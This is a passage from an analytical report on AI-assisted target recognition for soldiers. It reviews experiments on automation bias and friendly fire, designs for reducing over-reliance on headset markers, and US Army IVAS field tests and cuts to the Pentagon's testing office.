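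*Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009) tested how confusing appearances affect decisions to shoot. Thirty people played an unaided infantry soldier and learned to tell friends from enemies by uniform, rifle, direction of movement and whether the figure paused. The experimenters then gave a few figures one feature from the other side, such as a friend in the enemy's colour. Participants remained about equally good at telling the sides apart, but they became noticeably more cautious about firing when friends sometimes looked like enemies, and slightly less cautious when enemies sometimes looked like friends. They still engaged over 80 percent of the enemies in every block.

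Combat records provide no firmer baseline. *Who Goes There*, a report by the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), put friendly fire at 10 percent or more of total losses in the few historical cases with good data. Kogler gives about 2 percent for the two world wars, based on reported deaths. Both figures are shares of an army's losses, so they don't measure how often soldiers shoot when they meet someone on their own side. They also leave out civilians.

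The unaided error rate therefore ranges from under 4 percent to 68 percent depending on the task, so a headset cannot be judged against a single baseline. The only fair test is to compare the same soldiers on the same street with and without the display.

### A false warning before the encounter

Police officers often arrive with information from someone who is not there, as a soldier does when a scout has marked a doorway. Paul Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver, tested what happens when that information is wrong. According to *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a release from his university, officers with laser guns heard a recorded call about a possible trespasser, then watched a large video screen on which a man who matched the description quickly pulled a mobile phone from his pocket.

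Of the officers who heard only the basic call, 28 percent shot him. Of those who also heard an update that he "appeared to be holding a gun", 62 percent shot him. When the update said that he appeared to be talking on a phone, 6 percent did.

The study was large for this field, with 306 serving officers from 18 agencies, and Taylor assigned the updates at random, so the difference very probably came from their wording. Taylor attributes it to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The officers did not notice this effect. Afterwards, many attributed their decision to how the man's hand moved, and none mentioned the dispatcher, Taylor told Josh Kelety in Inlander's *Study*. Soldiers may also sincerely but wrongly say after a shooting that they judged the man for themselves, so an army can't learn how a marker affected their decisions by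 asking them.

The 6 percent result is as important as the 62 percent result. Correct information made officers' decisions much better than no information did, so Taylor rejects the idea that they simply protect themselves when in doubt. A headset that correctly labelled a phone might save residents' lives, but a soldier who trusts such a label could react late to a real gun.

How far these results apply to a headset is uncertain, because a spoken warning and a marker affect people differently. Taylor's officers heard the warning before they saw anyone, so they had time to picture an armed man. The warning had ended by the time they were watching the man's hand, and nothing covered the screen. A marker can appear at the same moment as the man and stay on him. It also shows which man it refers to, whereas a description might fit several people. This could make a marker more persuasive than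 the dispatcher. But software can remove a label when the phone comes into view, and a soldier who sees hundreds of markers can learn to doubt them, while Taylor's officers heard only one call.

A marker that reaches the headset over the network minutes before the squad enters the building is much closer to the dispatcher's update, as is an ordinary radio message that there is a gunman on the second floor. Armies have always passed on false reports of this kind, and the display would make them more numerous and more precise.

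A follow-up by Taylor suggests that holding the gun lower could reduce these errors. KUNM's *Low held gun can reduce police officer error study shows* describes a simulation in which 313 officers heard that a person appeared to have a gun. Of the officers who pointed their weapon at the person, 64 percent shot someone who was holding a phone, compared with 30 percent of those who kept the muzzle at about navel height. Officers using the lower position were 0.11 seconds slower. The 30 percent rate is close to the 28 percent who fired without any false warning in the first study, but the experiments were separate and the similarity may be a coincidence.

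A delay of 0.11 seconds matters to a soldier in a doorway, but it is much shorter than the time he would need to check a marker with another sensor. The remedy also requires no change to the software.

### Speed, exhaustion and fear

All these experiments put people under time pressure, but hardly any varied it deliberately. Kogler's silhouettes always stayed up for three or four seconds, so his results cannot show how people would have performed with only two. Wilson and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 13 people stood still, which let the researchers time each shot. Those who fired faster at enemies also shot more friends. Haste may not have caused the errors, however, because the comparison is between people, some of whom may be both hasty and careless.

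It is even harder to say whether soldiers check less under pressure. Kogler's device offers the best clue, because a soldier had to press a switch to use it. He recorded the timing of 1,025 queries, and the device was available for 1,080 targets, so the soldiers seem to have checked about 95 percent of them despite the short exposures. But they did this during a few five-minute runs in daylight, with an instructor nearby and a device they had just learned to use. Those conditions are very different from those of a patrol in its third week in a city.

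Greitzer and Andrews (2008) report in *Training Strategies* that historical reviews list stress and lack of sleep among the main causes of friendly fire. They also point to expectancy, the tendency to see what one expects to see, and argue that training should counter it in anxious and tired soldiers. This is Taylor's effect under greater pressure. But none of the shooting experiments above deliberately made people exhausted, and the threats in them were a laser, a video or a figure on a screen, so they can't show how much worse a frightened soldier would do, or whether fear would make him check a marker more carefully or not at all.

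### A marker in view and a decision to make

The study closest to a test of an AI targeting display comes from a US Army research centre. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, put 36 soldiers in virtual reality and analysed the results of 29. A simulated soldier with a box around him walked towards the participant along an urban corridor, starting 50 or 75 metres away. The participant had to classify him as friendly or enemy by his camouflage, which was sometimes a blend of the two sides' patterns, while watching nearby windows for a civilian.

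In some blocks of trials, the box had a threat reading above it, either a bar or a row of ten dots, that filled up as the estimated chance that the figure was an enemy rose. The reading was uncertain at first and became more accurate as the figure approached.

Soldiers made many mistakes with every display. They misclassified 48 percent of the figures whose camouflage was almost an even blend, and 27 percent of those with an unmixed pattern. The threat reading had little effect on the overall error rate.

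The type of display seemed to change which mistakes soldiers made. With only the box, they were reluctant to call anyone an enemy, which Gardony and colleagues attribute to their training to avoid friendly fire. When they said "enemy" about a figure in unmixed camouflage who had started at 75 metres, they were wrong 18 percent of the time with only the box and 33 percent of the time with the row of dots. The paper gives 39 percent for the bar, but that number falls outside its own error range and may be a misprint. For figures that started at 50 metres, soldiers remained reluctant to say "enemy" under every display.

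The ranges of uncertainty around 18 and 33 percent overlap, so the change could be much smaller. Its direction is still worrying, because soldiers seem to have let the simulated software override their caution about distant figures, for which it had the least information. Kogler's soldiers also relied more on their device when they could see less, but darkness did not affect that device. A camera with the same poor view as the soldier would become less reliable just as the soldier relied on it more.

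Gardony and colleagues describe the task as a lethal-force decision, but a soldier who answered wrongly lost only points. The points sped people up, cutting the average response time from 15.7 seconds in an earlier version of the task to 3.3. A programming error added a delay of about a second to the distant figures, so the team could not analyse whether the threat reading made soldiers faster. Every figure had a box, so the experiment did not test whether soldiers would have done better with nothing on the display. The earlier version compared two kinds of marker with no marker and found little difference in how well people classified the figure.

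No published experiment from 2024 to 2026 appears to have given participants both a weapon to fire and a head-worn display whose markers are sometimes wrong. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because the equipment would put soldiers in that situation. An army could fill much of the gap on a range like Kogler's, with laser rifles instead of live rounds. Soldiers would face pop-up figures holding rifles, brooms and phones, first without a headset and then with one that drew boxes around some of the wrong people. The testers would count how many residents and how many fighters each soldier shot. Most of the figures would have to be residents, since a range where two of every three figures are enemies mainly gives soldiers practice in firing.

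## Experiments on reducing over-reliance

An army could try to keep soldiers from trusting a headset too much by telling them how often its markers are wrong, or by displaying the software's confidence level with each marker. It could also change their training, or redesign the display so that they look for themselves first. Any of these changes might also lead soldiers to ignore correct markers, so a useful experiment has to count how often they do that as well as how often they follow wrong ones.

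### Telling soldiers how often the aid is right

A soldier who knows that only a third of the markers in a district are right has a reason to check each one. If he knows that nine in ten are right, he can check less and save time. He hears this in a briefing beforehand, so it takes no extra time when he has to decide.

Future officers do seem to respond to such information. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each pictured aircraft was friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from what the experimenters called an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters described some of these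 advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

Cadets changed their answer 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was supposedly well tested and 4.6 percent of the time when it was not. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. (A summary table in the same paper gives higher overall rates for both groups, so the comparison is more dependable than the exact percentages.)

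Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well judged, as it would have been if the descriptions had been true. But the experimenters chose right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, which the cadets could not have known. A manufacturer that advertised a headset as 98 percent accurate might influence them in the same way.

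Even an army that wanted to tell soldiers honestly how reliable a device is would have trouble choosing which figure to give. The rifle device in Kogler's live-fire experiment recognised 60 percent of friends and gave "unknown" for everyone else. His range had ten enemies and five friends, so 83 percent of the "unknown" results were enemies. With five enemies and ten friends, the same device would give "unknown" for all five enemies and four of the friends, so only 56 percent of those results would be enemies. A soldier told only the 60 percent figure could not work out either of the other two without knowing how many friends and enemies were on the range.

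Researchers have used a simulated rifle-mounted aid to study the effect of telling users how reliable the aid is. They measure reliance by people's general readiness to fire. To judge whether that reliance is appropriate, they have to compare it with the readiness that the mix of friends and enemies justifies. When the aid answers "unknown", people should be readier to fire if most of the targets it labels that way are enemies than if most are friends.

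Vague warnings appear to do little to reduce over-reliance. The students who searched for toy blocks knew the arrow might be wrong but still usually followed it when it was. In Bryant and Smith's second experiment, people who knew the map of friendly positions was out of date shot no fewer friends than people who did not know. Besides knowing that the display may be inaccurate, a soldier needs to know what to do differently, such as not firing at an unmarked figure near a teammate's last reported position.

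### Showing the software's doubt

A briefing can tell soldiers only how accurate the software is on average, but its confidence varies from marker to marker. If the display showed the confidence for each marker, soldiers could focus their checks on the least certain ones.

People often misread displays of probability. Gardony and colleagues, who tested threat readings on soldiers in virtual reality, note that even experts frequently misunderstand simple error bars. In earlier research they cite, people rated six ways to show uncertainty and found fuzziness the most intuitive and transparency the least. But blurring the box could make it harder to see when the software is unsure, which may be when the soldier most needs to see it. A separate gauge leaves the box clear but adds clutter.

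The team animated two gauges, the bar and the row of dots described earlier. The reading changed ten times a second and varied more when the simulated software was uncertain. The technique came from animated charts that show one possible value after another, so that viewers see the uncertainty as movement. The team tried dots as well as a bar because earlier research had found that people understand "three in ten" better than a percentage. A reading of 33 percent, for example, filled three dots.

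Gardony and colleagues predicted that the gauges would improve soldiers' decisions and that the dots would work best, but neither gauge clearly improved decisions. Soldiers took an average of 3.3 seconds to respond, enough time for about 33 readings. They were also watching the figure's camouflage and the nearby windows, so they may have had little attention left for how much the gauge was moving.

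The results for distant figures in unmixed camouflage suggest that the gauge instead made soldiers more likely to answer "enemy." With only the box, 18 percent of their "enemy" answers and 38 percent of their "friendly" answers were wrong. With the dots, 33 and 37 percent were wrong. If half of those figures were enemies, which fits the answers overall, soldiers mistook about 10 percent of friends for enemies with only the box and about 29 percent with the dots. They mistook about 55 percent of enemies for friends with only the box and about 42 percent with the dots.

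If these numbers are right, the dots made soldiers more likely to say "enemy" but no better at telling the sides apart. The numbers are as uncertain as the original estimates, but an army that added such a gauge to prevent wrong shots could cause more of them.

Tatasciore et al. (2024) tested an automated adviser that displayed a confidence level with each piece of advice. When confidence was low, people rejected more of the wrong advice, but also accepted less of the correct advice and took longer to decide. Overall, the confidence information made no difference to their performance.

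Showing people more of the basis for the advice worked better. They used the advice more accurately and reached correct decisions faster, with a lower workload. A headset could do something similar by showing an enlarged image of the object that the software had labelled a rifle. A soldier behind a wall could look at the image and see that the object was a broom, but in a doorway he would do better to look at the hands of the man holding it.

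Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or take a lot of effort to follow, especially among people who know little about AI.

### Learning about AI in general

Basic instruction in how AI works might make soldiers more careful, but a little knowledge could also make them overconfident. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for this pattern in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants did the same aircraft task later given to the cadets. The survey also measured how much they had heard about AI, what they knew about it, and whether they had used it or written computer programs.

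The table shows how likely people were to change their answer after advice from an AI, according to Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a moderate background in AI were the most easily swayed. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

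The advice was right about half the time, so changing an answer was sometimes the right choice. People with more background in AI seemed better at choosing when to change their answers. Among those who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that led to the right answer rose with background in AI, from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

If the pattern holds for soldiers, an hour's introduction to AI could do more harm than no introduction, because it might move them from the lowest level to the peak of over-reliance. But the survey did not test training. People who already knew a lot about AI probably differed from the others in many ways, so the results do not show how a course would change a soldier.

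Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public because the task needed no military knowledge and they saw no reason to expect soldiers to perform it differently. They also pointed out that fairly junior personnel, rather than senior officials, would use such an aid to identify aircraft.

The later study of cadets casts doubt on the assumption that soldiers and the public would perform alike. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public sample, which Kahn and colleagues drew from the earlier survey. Guessing would have given about 50 percent. When the AI's advice was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

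The paper's more prominent figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are lower, apparently because they are percentages of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which probably overstates their resistance to it. The cadets' 229 "rejections" came from 516 rounds, and the advice would have been right in only about 258 of those. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets refused correct advice about nine times out of ten, which is implausible. The count seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right. So the study does not show how much good advice the cadets missed by being cautious.

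The comparison also cannot show that West Point's training made the cadets more careful, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI far more familiar. The cadets also all came from one selective institution, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

A survey of the public can show that a kind of error exists and suggest who is prone to it, but it is a poor guide to how often trained soldiers would make that error. Neither group faced a person who might shoot them.

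### Practising with an aid that fails

Skill at the task itself may reduce over-reliance more than lessons about AI do. In the nine-country survey, people who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. Infantry could similarly practise telling rifles from brooms and phones in the dim, coarse images that a helmet camera produces, so that they can check the marker against their own judgment.

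Instructors could also let trainees see the headset fail. They could place false markers in a practice building, leave some gunmen unmarked, and tell the soldiers immediately afterwards which markers had been wrong. Soldiers would rarely get this feedback on patrol. They might also learn where the software usually fails, which would help them more than a general distrust of it.

A 2016 review quoted by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A training headset that always works perfectly could therefore prepare soldiers less well than one that sometimes performs badly.

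Training with false markers could make soldiers distrust the display too much. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people who had seen a system fail distrusted it even though it was usually very reliable. A soldier who has spent a week being fooled by false markers may ignore a marker over a real gunman. After the training, testers would need to count how often soldiers trust false markers and how often they ignore correct ones, then repeat the test some weeks later.

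The training that Greitzer and Andrews recommend for anxious and tired soldiers is an untested research proposal, but it deals with a problem that practice in a quiet classroom would not address.

### Judging before the marker appears

Designers could instead change when the soldier sees the software's marker. If he has to decide for himself before it appears, the marker cannot influence his first judgement, and agreement between the two is stronger evidence that the judgement is right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the advice and verify it independently.

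Everyone in the aircraft experiments gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the experiments cannot show how many errors this order prevented. It did not prevent all of them, since some people whose first answer was right still switched to the AI's wrong one.

Making a soldier record his own judgment before he sees the AI's suits identification much better than search, since he cannot judge a man he has not found. If the headset hid every marker until he had looked at the right window, it would lose the main advantage of markers. It could instead show a plain marker to draw his eye and hold back the word "armed" until he pressed a button for friend, enemy or unsure. Pressing the button would take time, and a soldier with both hands on his rifle might press anything to make the label appear.

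An officer considering a request for artillery could follow the same procedure more easily. She could look at the drone video and record what she saw before the screen showed her the squad's label. A minute's delay may be acceptable for that decision, although the squad on the stairs would have to wait during it.

### Delaying the marker

A delay would also give the soldier time to form his own view, without requiring him to press a button. The display could wait one second after the software found a possible gunman before it drew anything. If the soldier saw the man first, his judgement would be independent of the software.

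In one second, however, a soldier could check only two or three of the 32 windows across the street, if each took the 0.4 seconds that Warden and colleagues' students seemed to need per object. A delay long enough for a proper search would be useless to a soldier who leans around a corner for only three seconds, and the gunman might fire during the delay.

The software could also show its answer only when the soldier asks for it. Kogler's rifle device worked this way and did not delay his soldiers' first shots on average. But none of the shooting experiments described above compared answers given on request with answers shown automatically, or held back a marker to see whether people judged better.

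### Marking places without naming threats

The display could mark a window with a plain box or a neutral arrow and leave the soldier to decide who is there. This would keep most of the help with searching without labeling anyone's intentions.

The closest test is the box without a gauge in Gardony and colleagues' experiment. It kept soldiers cautious about calling distant figures enemies, but if the calculation above is roughly right, they also missed more of the real enemies. Boxes without a gauge also appeared by mistake on some of the civilians in the windows, but the paper does not report how soldiers reacted to those boxes.

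A neutral marker can still cause attentional tunnelling, since the arrow in the earlier experiments caused it just by pointing. Soldiers may also treat the marker as a warning, especially if the software marks only people who seem to be carrying weapons.

### Marking friends and never enemies

A display that marks only friends never marks anyone as a target. Of the four changes to the display, this one has the most direct evidence, because experimenters have compared friend-marking aids with no aid. Kogler did so with live ammunition, and Bryant and Smith did so in a simulation. In both experiments, friendly fire fell with no clear drop in the share of enemies that people shot.

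Neither experiment included residents. On Kogler's range, everyone the perfect device left unidentified was an enemy. Suppose instead that a building contains eight teammates, thirty residents and three fighters, and the display correctly marks every teammate. Of the 33 people without a symbol, three are fighters, or about 9 percent. A soldier who had learned on the range to fire at anyone unmarked would be wrong about the other 30.

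Marking only friendly soldiers could protect the squad but put residents in more danger if soldiers came to treat anyone unmarked as hostile. Its benefits also depend on up-to-date positions for those friendly soldiers, and it does not help the squad find a gunman. An army could reduce the risk to residents by training soldiers on ranges where most unmarked figures are harmless. It would then have to test whether the training made them hesitate longer over real fighters.

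### The seconds that checking takes

Warden and colleagues' experiment with toy blocks gives a rough idea of how much time careful checking would take. The arrow saved students about ten seconds per search. When it was wrong, those who overruled it took about 30 seconds longer than those who followed it.

If a soldier checked every arrow that thoroughly, he would finish about 20 seconds later than with no arrow. If he could check only the wrong ones, a sixth of the total, the checks would add an average of five seconds per search and he would keep half of the time saved. Displaying the software's confidence in each arrow is an attempt to show him which ones are wrong, and it helps only if the confidence shown is lower for wrong arrows.

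Many checks in combat would be quicker than searching a room full of blocks. A glance at a man's hands, for example, may take half a second. But the soldier still has to fit that glance into the time before the man might fire, along with any pause to press a button, wait for a delayed marker or take a second look through the rifle sight.

When a marker appears across a street, a soldier can get behind a wall before checking it, but in a bedroom doorway he has no time to do that. Armies want the display so that soldiers can act sooner, and every second spent on required checks reduces that advantage.

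## Army field tests of the headsets

The experiments described so far tested cues, usually without the equipment a soldier would wear to see them. From 2019 to 2024, the Army tested the equipment itself, trying successive versions of IVAS on soldiers in about ten trials. It learned a lot about screens, sensors and batteries, but the public results contain almost nothing about target recognition. In the most thorough trial, in June 2022, an infantry company did better with its existing equipment than with IVAS.

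### What an operational test can show

In an operational test, ordinary soldiers use the equipment on missions like those they would carry out in war, often for days at a time and against other soldiers who play the enemy. Warden and colleagues could trace many of their students' errors to an arrow because they changed little else. In an operational test, many things vary at once, so if a company loses a mock battle, the testers may be unable to tell whether the cause was a dim display, a flat battery or a bad order. But the test can reveal problems that an hour in a laboratory probably would not, such as lenses that fog up on the second night, or that half the soldiers have taken the headset off by then.

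A manufacturer's demonstration is usually weaker evidence than either, because the company chooses the place and the task and can leave poor results unreported.

The Army runs its own tests. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, approves the plans for the most important ones, sends observers and reports to Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 after cases such as the M16 rifle, which failed in combat. POGO, a watchdog group, says troops had received the rifle without adequate testing. By law, CBS News reports, a weapon system cannot go into full production until the office has assessed it.

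Most of the IVAS trials were less formal. In several, which the Army called Soldier Touchpoints, soldiers tried a prototype so that its designers could improve the next one. Such trials are useful for finding design flaws, such as a badly placed button, but they are a poor test of whether a unit fights better with the headset unless a similar unit does the same things without it.

### The trials of 2019 to 2021

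In March 2019, at Fort Pickett in Virginia, small teams of soldiers and marines tried a HoloLens 2 fitted with a thermal sensor and the Army's map software. They navigated indoors and outdoors, looked for hidden people in a darkened room, and cleared six rooms of a real building while the headset showed them virtual enemies.

The testers recorded whether people completed each task and asked for their opinions, which were favourable overall. DOT&E recommended a harder test, in which platoons with IVAS and a platoon without it would each face a strong opposing force. Surveys could not measure whether IVAS met the programme's stated goal of making units more lethal.

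The second trial ran for almost four weeks that autumn. By then the headset also had low-light cameras, satellite positioning and a tactical radio, and it could show the picture from the rifle's sight. Soldiers used that picture to detect and engage targets quickly from different firing positions. But DOT&E reported that the headset sometimes restricted their view, and that the shock of firing could make the screen go blank or freeze until it recovered by itself. A targeting display with this fault would lose its markers just after the first shot.

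Soldiers reported that they moved faster by day because they no longer had to work out where they were, although the headset sometimes showed the wrong position. At night, the images from the low-light and thermal sensors were too poor for some of the navigation tasks. The thermal picture also lagged enough to make walking difficult. Soldiers could detect people standing in the open under a bright moon, but they got worse at it as the moonlight faded. They also complained about fogged lenses and about "light discipline", because an enemy might see light from the headset.

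A platoon of 49 then carried out ambushes and attacks against a squad playing the enemy. IVAS helped most with keeping formation, and it let the platoon detect opponents who would otherwise have stayed hidden. It was least useful indoors, at night and in close contact, which is how much of the fighting in a city happens.

Special Forces soldiers and Army Rangers liked "person of interest identification", the feature in the published trials that comes closest to AI target recognition. The term would normally mean software that compares a face with a list of wanted people, but DOT&E does not explain how the feature worked or report how often it identified the wrong person. The soldiers' approval does not show that it was accurate, since Monfort and colleagues found that people's trust in an aid was a poor guide to how it affected their performance. Even an accurate version would suit a checkpoint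 better than the street in the earlier example, because a gunman at a window is unlikely to be on the list or to show his face for long.

The same elite soldiers thought most of the headset's other functions were no better than the equipment they already carried. Paratroopers from the 82nd Airborne Division and the marines were more enthusiastic, perhaps because their existing equipment was worse.

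In the autumn trial, squads also cleared a building full of virtual enemies, hostages and civilians, who reacted to the soldiers. Afterwards the squads received feedback on their shots fired, kills and shots received. DOT&E published no figures from this feedback, which could have shown how often soldiers wearing the headset shot a civilian.

Public accounts of the tests give less detail after 2019. The Army tested the first rugged version in October and November 2020. In April 2021 it sent a company on a 48-hour mission and compared soldiers with IVAS to soldiers with the equipment then in use. DOT&E put the findings in an edition marked "Controlled Unclassified Information", a label that restricts distribution without making a document secret. That edition assesses whether units with IVAS could tell enemy from friendly forces, so the Army has had evidence on this since early 2021.

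In December 2020, the Pentagon allowed the Army to buy up to 10,000 headsets on condition that it fixed the problems found that autumn. The fixes took longer than planned, and the Army postponed its main test from September 2021 to May 2022.

### The June 2022 test

The Army held the test at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, under a plan that DOT&E had approved. An infantry company wearing IVAS 1.0 carried out two 72-hour missions. Another 72-hour mission used current equipment, including night-vision goggles and Nett Warrior.

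Soldiers also fired live ammunition on three ranges. They shot individually from fixed positions on the first, advanced in pairs on the second, and advanced as a squad on the third. They completed every range by day and by night, once with IVAS and once with their usual equipment.

DOT&E found that the company accomplished its missions more successfully with its current equipment than with IVAS. On the range for pairs, soldiers using IVAS hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them. AI markers in a later headset would save soldiers time only if they more than made up for this kind of delay.

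Three missions are weak evidence on their own. Even if the equipment had made no difference, the mission with current equipment would have gone best a third of the time by chance. Soldiers had also had much longer to get used to their old goggles. The shooting results strengthen the evidence because they measure something separate, but DOT&E's public account includes no scores and compares the equipment on only one of the three ranges. The finding that the company performed worse with IVAS 1.0 is therefore fairly credible, but the public can't tell how much worse.

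Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom. Symptoms included disorientation, dizziness, eyestrain, headaches, motion sickness, nausea, neck strain and tunnel vision. Tunnel vision is a physical symptom, unlike attentional tunnelling, but either could make a soldier miss a man in a doorway.

The Army restricted DOT&E's full 79-page report, but Bloomberg obtained a summary. More than 80 percent of the soldiers who felt discomfort had symptoms in less than three hours, according to Bloomberg's article in Stars and Stripes. More than half of the soldiers reported symptoms, which implies that at least two in five had them within three hours, on missions that lasted three days. The public findings do not establish the cause. Weight on the neck and delayed images are both plausible causes, and a lighter headset would fix only the first.

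Soldiers also complained that IVAS 1.0 was cumbersome and unreliable, limited their side vision, showed too little in low light, and made shooting difficult. They said they could not distinguish friend from foe.

That last complaint was more likely about the picture, in which a dim figure's uniform could be hard to make out, than about AI. DOT&E's description of IVAS 1.0 mentions no software that labelled people as friends or enemies. A poor picture would still be a serious problem for an AI display, because a soldier who cannot recognise a teammate through the headset cannot check whether the AI has marked that person correctly.

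The reliability results were mixed. In a March trial, a previous version had met the requirement for the average time between failures that stop the whole system. In June that time was shorter than in March and shorter than for a 2021 version, yet DOT&E described it as improving. The average time between failures of essential functions had not improved since 2021. This second measure may matter more to soldiers, because it includes failures such as losing the rifle-sight picture while the map still works.

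Nickolas Guertin, then the director of DOT&E, wrote that leaders and soldiers reported that the headset "enhanced navigation and coordination of unit movements". The results of the 2019 trials were similar. These benefits come from the map functions. But according to the same summary, they also indicated that the headset did not help them complete the mission. Guertin recommended that the Army reduce the discomfort and improve the sensors, the display and the reliability before going ahead with the headset.

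Doug Bush, the Army's head of acquisition, replied that the Army had done a thorough evaluation and was fully aware of the concerns. He said the finding about "physical impairment" overstated the problem, but that the Army would still make significant improvements to comfort and fit and was changing its schedule to allow time for solutions. His published statement gave no figures to support a lower estimate of the symptoms.

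In its next annual report, DOT&E wrote that it could not determine the effectiveness of IVAS 1.0 because the version tested did not represent what the Army would produce. The June results still describe what happened to a company of soldiers who wore the tested version, but they are weaker evidence about later designs, which the Army needed to test separately.

### The redesign that missed its test

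Version 1.1 kept the same shape but had a better low-light sensor and more stable software. For version 1.2, Microsoft made the display flat and hinged, so that a soldier could flip it up, and moved the computer from the chest to the back of the helmet.

Breaking Defense reported that Microsoft made the first 20 sets essentially by hand. Ten improved sets followed in December 2023, and soldiers from the 10th Mountain Division tried them for five days in January at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey. An Army spokesperson said the trial was meant to check that the prototypes still met their design objectives, but he disclosed no findings.

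In August 2024, two squads tried the headset at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State. The Army wanted to know whether it worked better with soldiers' weapons, whether the sensors met their requirements, and whether its network could support robots. DOT&E observed that year's trials but noted that they were not operational tests and that the programme office had not intended them to take place in realistic conditions.

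DOT&E recommended a realistic and stressful assessment of version 1.2, and the Army scheduled one for April 2025. DOT&E recorded that the Army cancelled the assessment that month and ended the whole line of headsets, so nobody found out whether version 1.2 would have reversed the June 2022 result. The Army and the GAO later disagreed about how good version 1.2 was, but no operational test supports either view.

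### What is public about the SBMC trials

Most public information about trials of the new headsets comes from the companies that make them. Anduril held its trial with the 75th Ranger Regiment at the company's test site in Seattle, "in field-like conditions", according to Quay Barnett. The company wanted the soldiers' comments for its next design. DefenseScoop and Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2* both relied on Anduril's briefing, so neither article independently confirms the other.

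Neither account gives the number of Rangers, the tasks they did or any result, so they don't show whether anyone fought better with the headset. Barnett said improvements to the controls had cut some functions from about 21 button clicks to two. A soldier can also clear the display quickly to see only the scene in front of him, which is sensible given what is known about clutter.

The Rangers who tried IVAS in 2019 were among its harsher critics, so their opinion of the new headset would be useful to have, if the Army lets Anduril publish it. Testers should also measure the delay in the planned night screens, because lag in the thermal image made walking difficult in 2019.

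Elbit America said in March that it would deliver and test prototypes during 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort*. Rivet says it has delivered 70 prototypes, and L3Harris and Anduril planned to have a goggle ready for the Army's summer exercise, which Janes identified as Project Convergence. No results from any of these devices appear to be public.

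The Army has released a photograph of a soldier from the 10th Mountain Division using stand-in SBMC equipment at Camp Beauregard in Louisiana. According to the caption, he was communicating with other soldiers during the first "Continuous Operational Learning and Test" mission.

### The missing count of wrong markers

None of these public accounts gives a rate of false alarms or missed targets for AI target recognition. In 2019 DOT&E wrote that the Army intended IVAS to use artificial intelligence and machine learning, but its reports on later versions cover images, navigation, shooting, comfort and breakdowns. The restricted editions may contain more on telling friend from enemy. A classified annex covers how vulnerable IVAS 1.0 was to hacking and electronic warfare, so readers without access cannot tell how easily an enemy could jam the headset or feed it false positions.

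An Army test could produce the missing figures with methods DOT&E had already discussed. For IVAS, the office planned to combine headset recordings with data from the laser equipment soldiers wear in exercises, which records who shot whom. If the headset also logged each marker, testers could compare the markers with the known position and role of everyone in the practice town. They would need actors playing residents as well as soldiers playing fighters.

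They would also need many actors. Suppose a headset falsely marks 2 percent of harmless people. If it were tested once on each of 100 actors playing residents, it would mark none of them about 13 percent of the time. A headset with a 3 percent false-alarm rate would also get a perfect score in about one test in 20, yet in the invented district of 1,000 people it would mark about 30 residents and only nine fighters. A perfect score in a single company exercise would therefore not prove much, and testers would have to repeat the exercise with different people, streets and light.

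### Cuts to the office that checks the tests

DOT&E would normally insist on such a test, but it is much smaller than it was in 2022. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The GAO instead counts authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30.

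Hegseth argued that the office had redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that his memo projected savings of $300 million a year. The individual services still run the tests. Former officials, less alarmed than some critics, said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025).

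DOT&E's second opinion mattered for IVAS, however, because without it the public might have heard only from the Army's acquisition chief, who thought the report on the June 2022 test overstated the physical symptoms.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff told the auditors that they had to cover more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. These employees have an interest in defending their office, but no one disputes the drop in staff.

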